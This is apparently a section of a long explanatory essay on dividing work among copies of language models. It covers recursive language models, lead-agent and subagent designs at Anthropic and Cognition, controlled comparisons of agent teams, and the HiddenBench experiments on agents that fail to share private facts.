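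| Up to three layers | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The zero for 1,000 documents means little, because the material was far too long for GPT-5's context window. The two lists are a fairer comparison, since both fit in it. On the long list, one layer of helpers raised the score by 12 points, but with only 50 questions this could be chance. The difference on pairs is much too large to be chance.

The most informative comparison for factored cognition is between the root model with no helpers and the root model with one layer of them. On code and on the 1,000 documents, helpers added only three or four points. Most of the improvement there came from letting one model search the text and read what it chose. Helpers added 20 points on the long list and 14 on pairs, where a model has to judge what many separate entries mean. So the success of recursive language models is partly evidence for good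 search, and only partly evidence for dividing the thinking.

The running summary did reasonably well on the 1,000 documents but got almost nothing right on pairs. A smaller model wrote the summaries, which may have lowered the scores a little. But summarizing also means discarding entries before it is clear which others they will match, just as the chain of crowd workers discarded topics from the psychology courses.

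Helpers can help answer questions about pairs of entries without seeing two entries together. If a question depends on each entry's type, the helpers can classify the entries one at a time and a program can do the matching. For a list of 1,000 entries, this takes 1,000 judgments, although there are 499,500 pairs. Zhang and colleagues observed a root model delegating this line-by-line classification, while models without helpers had to rely on keywords.

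The method works because the question specifies which property of an entry matters, as when a worker knows which of 20 facts to ask for. The method would not find the snow and the hot wall unless the root model had already identified the officers' hands as a possible clue.

Still, unlike the crowds, the root can return to the documents with a new theory. If it finds one alias, it can have every helper look for others, then search for all the names. It could then correct an early mistake such as ignoring Devon Citopper.

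### A good division still has to come from somewhere

The root has to choose its questions before reading most of the material. Zhang and colleagues found that its first attempt at dividing the work mattered a lot. Models often recovered from a bad start, but they did better when their instructions included an example of dividing a task, even if the example came from an unrelated task.

A second experiment measured this more directly. It used difficult problems made of parts that depend on one another, which test reasoning rather than the reading of long texts. GPT-5.2, a later model, tackled them by itself, as a recursive language model, and as a recursive language model with hints from the researchers about how to break the problems down. The table gives the percentage it solved:

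| | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 by itself | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| Recursive, no hints | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 50.6 |
| Recursive, with hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the recursive method did very well on chess and logic but solved far fewer of the problems in maths and computer science. With hints, it beat the single model in every subject. So the maths problems could be divided, but the model often failed to divide them well by itself. Turkomatic's crowd workers had similar trouble until a requester edited their plans. Lack of effort and lack of ability cannot be the only reasons for bad plans, because a strong model doesn't lack effort and GPT-5.2 is much better at maths than most crowd workers.

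More levels of delegation can also make things worse. On the long list, a different model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 48.0 with one layer of helpers, 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. It often made coding mistakes, and with more layers its helpers had to write code too, so they added more. GPT-5 made fewer of these mistakes, and its score on pairs rose with every layer. The deep trees that Ought imagined depend on workers who can divide a problem competently at every level.

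Models can learn some of this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks. Its performance as a recursive model improved by a median of 28% across the four tests. They focused on the root's role, because a model that reasons well in general is already a fairly good helper. This is encouraging for Christiano and colleagues' plan to learn from demonstrations of how to split questions, although a smaller model that learns by copying is limited by how the larger model splits them.

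### What a longer window can change

The size of a context window is a poor guide to how much text a model can use reliably. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 texts ranging from about 8,000 to a million tokens. It was good at finding one phrase in a large amount of unrelated text. Its accuracy fell at shorter lengths when the answer depended on nearly every line, and at still shorter lengths when the answer depended on pairs of lines. On the pairs task in the table, it scored 0.1 out of 100, although the text filled only about an eighth of its window. The older models that Xu and colleagues tested also became rapidly worse at looking up values after some tens of thousands of tokens, though most of them could accept 128,000.

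Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the specific lengths are probably out of date. The differences between the tasks are more likely to last. If a list becomes ten times as long, a model looking for one phrase still has only one phrase to find, but a model classifying every entry has ten times as many judgments to make, and a model comparing every pair has about a hundred times as many comparisons. A context window ten times larger can hold the longer list, but it doesn't necessarily enable the model to do all that work.

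A large context window mostly removes the need to divide jobs of the size that researchers gave to crowds. A model can read all of *Hard Feelings*, or all the passages about a blocked drain. But a collection of 1,000 documents, which was 22 to 40 times the size of GPT-5's window, still has to be divided. Even if a window could hold that collection, larger ones would not fit, and questions about pairs could become difficult long before the window was full.

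Researchers could also run a cleaner experiment with copies of a model than with people, because the copies would all have the same ability and the same willingness to work. They could write a new mystery about as long as the bomb plot, since the solution to a published one may be in the model's training data. One copy would read all fifteen documents, and fifteen other copies would read one each and pass on their findings. If only the copy with all the documents solved the mystery, the researchers could give the other fifteen a list of aliases, or a second round of questions, and measure how much of the difference disappeared.

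## Do teams of AI agents need one agent that sees the whole task?

Companies already sell systems that divide work among copies of a language model. Each copy is an agent, meaning it repeatedly uses a tool such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a common design, a lead agent plans the work, gives parts of it to other agents and combines their reports.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains how the company uses this design to answer research questions with its Claude models:

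1. The lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and saves it in a separate memory, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates several subagents, often three to five at once. Each one receives an objective, a format for its report, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. Each subagent searches in its own context window and reports what it found.
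4. The lead combines the reports. If something is missing, it can change the plan and create more subagents.
5. Another agent goes back to the documents to add citations to the finished answer.

When the lead writes its answer, it has the question, the plan and the reports, but it hasn't read most of the pages the reports are based on, and no other agent has read them all. This is close to one level of Ought's tree, except that the lead can read much longer reports and then ask new questions.

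A subagent must decide what is worth reporting without knowing what the others have found. While the subagents work, the lead can't redirect them and they can't talk to each other, so one agent's discovery can't change another's search until the next round. In early versions, the lead gave vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's searches about supply chains in 2025.

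Anthropic compares the loss of detail in reports to a "game of telephone". To prevent this, it suggests letting subagents save their work in files and send the lead agent a short reference. This protects a table or a piece of code from copying errors. It helps less with a clue that nobody recognises, because the lead agent still needs a reason to open the file.

### The case for one agent with the full history

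In Anthropic's tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. One of the questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A team can divide that question by company, and the answer for each company doesn't depend on the others.

The team also used many more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On another test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from doing more work rather than from dividing it. Anthropic advised against using teams when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which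 it said was true of most coding.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had published the opposite advice a day earlier. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines a team of agents copying the video game Flappy Bird. The subagent building the background misunderstands its task and makes scenery that belongs in a Super Mario game, while another builds a bird that moves the wrong way. A final agent then has to combine two parts that don't fit.

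Sending every agent the original request, and even the full record of the work so far, would prevent some of these misunderstandings. But two agents with identical information can still choose different visual styles. If a job leaves ten such choices open, and the agents have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all ten only about 35% of the time.

In a building job, each agent needs to know what the others are deciding as they work, and no overview given at the start can contain that. In the bomb plot, by contrast, all the documents existed before anyone started.

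Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works through the whole job in order and keeps its full history. If the history gets too long, another model can compress it into the main events and decisions, though he warned that this is hard to get right. The compressed history is also an overview, shared between the agent's earlier and later steps.

Anthropic and Cognition both sell what they describe, and neither account is a controlled experiment. Their advice also conflicts less than the titles of the two accounts suggest. Anthropic was writing about research, where subagents mostly read, and Cognition was writing about software, where they also make changes. Yan approved of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, because as of June 2025 its subagents usually answered questions and left the main agent to write the code.

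### Cognition's change of mind

By April 2026 Cognition was selling teams of agents as well. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still opposes groups of agents that all write code at once, but reports good results when several agents contribute ideas and only one makes the changes.

Yan's most surprising example is an agent that checks Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. It works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan says this is because the checker isn't tied to the writing agent's assumptions, and because a model reasons better without hours of earlier work in its context window. This is encouraging for factored evaluation, although the checker, unlike Ought's judges, can look up anything it needs in the code. The writing agent then uses its wider knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which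 criticisms to act on.

For larger jobs, a manager Devin splits up the work, starts other Devins and coordinates them. Managers gave overly detailed instructions when they had little context on the code, and they wrote as if the other agents had the same context they did. Crowd requesters make the same mistakes when they write instructions for a stranger. The other agents also didn't pass on discoveries unless Cognition specifically worked on getting them to do so.

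Anthropic has also moved toward teams of coding agents, at least in demonstrations. Yan mentions a project in which many agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code to build a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and a trial feature that lets a smaller Claude model consult a larger one. So by 2026 both companies were using several agents, and Yan thought they had agreed from the start that read-only agents were the best place to begin.

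### Teams with the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared arrangements of agents under more controlled conditions. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions, and aimed to give each the same total budget.

Independent agents never communicated, and a program simply joined their answers together. In a team with a lead, the subagents communicated only with the lead, which checked and combined their work. In a team without a lead, all the agents read each other's messages and tried to reach agreement. The table gives average scores out of 100:

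| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Team with a lead | Team without a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Finding information on web pages | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft, a building game | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

The teams with and without a lead scored within five points of each other on all five tasks, and the team without one did better on three. Some of these differences could be due to chance, especially in the software test, which used only 20 problems for each model. But the results give no sign that a lead is necessary. Communication made a larger difference, since independent agents did worse than both kinds of team on every task in the table.

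Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study company filings, news and operations separately. Even independent agents achieved about 70% of the improvement of the team with a lead. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several agents look at the material, and a smaller part came from having the lead combine their findings.

In the Minecraft task, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. The lead agent had an overview of the task but made things worse by creating three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the materials and one to make the object, when only the last was necessary.

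In one version of the web test, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies' models, teams with a weak lead and strong subagents did better than teams with a strong lead and weak subagents. We would expect the opposite if the lead's main job were to understand the whole problem. The lead may have mostly passed information between the subagents, though the test covered only one type of task.

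A lead does seem to reduce the loss of context. Single agents failed to use a needed fact or relationship that had already come up in 16% to 25% of cases. The figure was 8.3% for teams with a lead, 11.2% for teams whose agents talked to each other without a lead, and 24.1% for independent agents. So teams gained most of this benefit without a lead.

The paper also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a lead. These figures are estimates of how much extra work errors caused, not of how many answers were wrong. A comparison of failure rates shows an increase of at most about 1.3 times. The amplification figure also did not predict performance by itself once the researchers accounted for other factors.

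The best-supported result was that adding agents helped little, or did harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems. If that holds for newer models, teams will become less useful on tasks of a fixed difficulty as models improve.

The token budgets may not have been equal, and they were small. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of tokens, but teams with a lead had about the same success rate as single agents and only a third as many successes per token. Both figures can be right only if the teams used about three times as many tokens, which would have favoured the teams. The stated average was also only 4,800 tokens per attempt, fewer than in the bomb plot's documents, so a single agent never had to handle more material than fits in its context window. Anthropic expects a team to help most when the material doesn't fit.

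### When each agent holds a different clue

Groups of people also have trouble combining what their members know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a way to study this problem, now called the hidden profile. Suppose four people have to choose between two candidates. All four know the same three good things about Anna, and each also knows one good thing about Ben that nobody else knows. Each person prefers Anna because they know three good things about her and only one about Ben, but the group as a whole knows four good things about Ben and three about Anna.

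The group can find the better candidate just by talking, but people tend to talk about what they all know. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 review of many such experiments found that groups discussed shared facts considerably more than facts that only one member knew. They were also much less likely to choose correctly than groups whose members all had the full information.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such problems for language models, called HiddenBench. In one problem, four agents must choose a safe destination. They all receive seven facts, which make a town beyond a tunnel and a city across a bridge look better than a hill. Each agent also receives one fact of its own:

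- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two together show that the tunnel is unsafe. As with the van in the murder case, each fact means much less without the other fact in its pair.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after a discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The groups did worse even though they did more work, since they talked for several rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67% for groups and 98% for single agents. The researchers also tested people on three of the problems. Human groups scored 39% after a discussion, and individuals with all the facts scored 60%.

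These problems are probably harder for groups than most real work. The shared facts are chosen to point to the wrong answer, and nobody tells the agents that the others know different things. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 problems, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 could usually solve when given all the facts but rarely when given only some. So HiddenBench is a good test of whether agents share what they know, but it can't show how often a team will face such a problem.

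Its most useful result comes from changing how the agents communicate. The researchers tried the following changes on 18 problems:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| A "secretary" summarises the discussion after each round | 24% | 71% |
| A short set of rules for the discussion | 80% | 73% |
| A program reveals every agent's facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

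When every agent had all the facts, the groups hardly ever failed, even with nobody in charge. The groups that failed when the facts were divided could reason well enough, but their agents had not told each other what they knew. A secretary can't fix this completely, because it can summarise only what the agents have already said. Later workers on the bomb plot had the same problem with facts that nobody had extracted.

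The short set of rules is the most promising result for factored cognition. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that matter to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and remaining doubts, and the group votes. No agent leads the discussion, and the rules don't reveal that the agents have different information.

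In the bridge example, each agent has eight facts and shares at most four. If the agents picked four at random, they would share all the private facts in only one of every sixteen discussions. They seem to have chosen much better than chance. Having to argue against the leading option probably helped, because the private facts are the best arguments against it.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting score of 17% on these 18 problems may be unusually low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% in ordinary discussions of all 65 problems. Still, 73% is higher than both scores.

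Li, Naito and Shirado found that larger groups did worse. Discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. They used only five to seven problems for most group sizes, so the exact figures are unreliable. The decline is still plausible, because larger groups have more private facts to bring out and every extra agent repeats the shared ones.

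### Failures in teams that have a coordinator

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work, from seven systems. They studied 150 of them closely and identified 14 types of failure in three categories. In system design failures, agents break the instructions for the task or don't know when to stop. In misalignment between agents, they ignore each other or drift from the task. In verification failures, nobody checks the result properly. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an earlier version of the study put 42% of failures in the first category, 37% in the second and 21% in the third.

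In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), repeated steps account for 15.7% of failures, disobeying the task's instructions for 11.8%, and withholding information for only 0.8%. Someone who reads a record can easily see that an agent repeated a step, but will rarely notice a fact that an agent never mentioned unless they already know that it mattered. This may explain why the share for withheld information is so low, even though withheld facts caused most of the trouble in HiddenBench.

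The systems in the study also gave agents less opportunity to keep facts to themselves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that these systems had a shared workspace and an orchestrator, or coordinator. For teams whose agents hold private information, the paper adds types of failure that have no counterpart among the 14, such as failing to discover a capability. Other types, such as handing out work without integrating the result, occur in both kinds of team.

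Since the teams that Cemri and colleagues studied had an orchestrator, their failures show that a coordinator isn't enough. The study can't show whether a coordinator is necessary, because that would require similar teams without one. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all the failures. They argue that even organisations of "sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is bad, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes.

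Teams can also fail because agents trust each other too much. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case in which agents criticised each other's estimates until the only one with the right view gave in. In another, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but the second closely resembles how crowd workers handled the mistake about the carpet.

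An agent in charge of a whole project can also lack the judgment to direct it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage per question. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the papers it produced and clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

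Kirgis and colleagues partly blame poor judgment about what counts as publishable research. The agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed direction. It spent less than half the money. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agent mostly added caveats to its findings instead of rethinking the research.

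The study didn't compare a team with a single agent, and the researchers don't attribute the failures to divided information. It does show that an agent can have the necessary criticism and still not know what to do with it. A second test on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures. The sample was only two papers, and the researchers planned to repeat the work with newer models.

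### Is a lead necessary or only cheaper?

The other agents could in principle work out anything that a lead works out from the reports if they each received every report. The main drawback is the amount of reading. Suppose *n* agents each write a 500-token report. If a lead reads them all and sends each agent 500 tokens of instructions, the team reads 1,000*n* tokens in total. Without a lead, each agent reads the other *n* − 1 reports, for a total of 500*n*(*n* − 1) tokens.

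| Agents | Tokens read with a lead | Tokens read without a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 4,950,000 |

A lead doesn't reduce communication in a team of three agents, and reduces it substantially only in larger teams. This agrees with the experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which mostly small teams took about 28 turns with a lead and 26 without one. The pattern supports the view that a lead is an efficient way to share context. HiddenBench also supports this view, because groups without a lead did very well once every agent had the facts.

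Those successes don't mean that a team can do without an overview. When the program revealed everything, every agent saw the whole problem, which is the opposite of factored cognition. In the teams without a lead, every agent read the others' messages. Only the independent agents had no overview, and they did well mainly on financial analysis, where the parts of the job hardly depend on each other.

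The team also has to settle choices that have several good answers, such as the visual style of a game. Agents can vote, follow a fixed rule or let one of them make all the changes, as Cognition does, and none of these methods requires a lead that understands the whole job. Voting on every small choice would be slow, though, so a single decision-maker may again be the most efficient solution.

For some jobs, a program can check the whole result. Yan notes that the best-known projects with many agents, including the compiler and a web browser with 200,000 lines of code, had a simple test for success. An agent that breaks something in a compiler can find out by running it, even if no agent understands the entire program. The test does part of a coordinator's work, whether or not the team also has a lead. Nobody can run a theory of a murder case to see whether it fails.

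A lead can also read only a limited number of reports. If its context window holds 200,000 tokens and each report takes 2,000, it can read at most 100. A larger team needs leads who report to other leads, as in Ought's tree.

One problem Yan considers unsolved is how an agent can pass on a discovery that should change what the other agents are doing. Devon Citopper's real name was such a discovery in the bomb plot.
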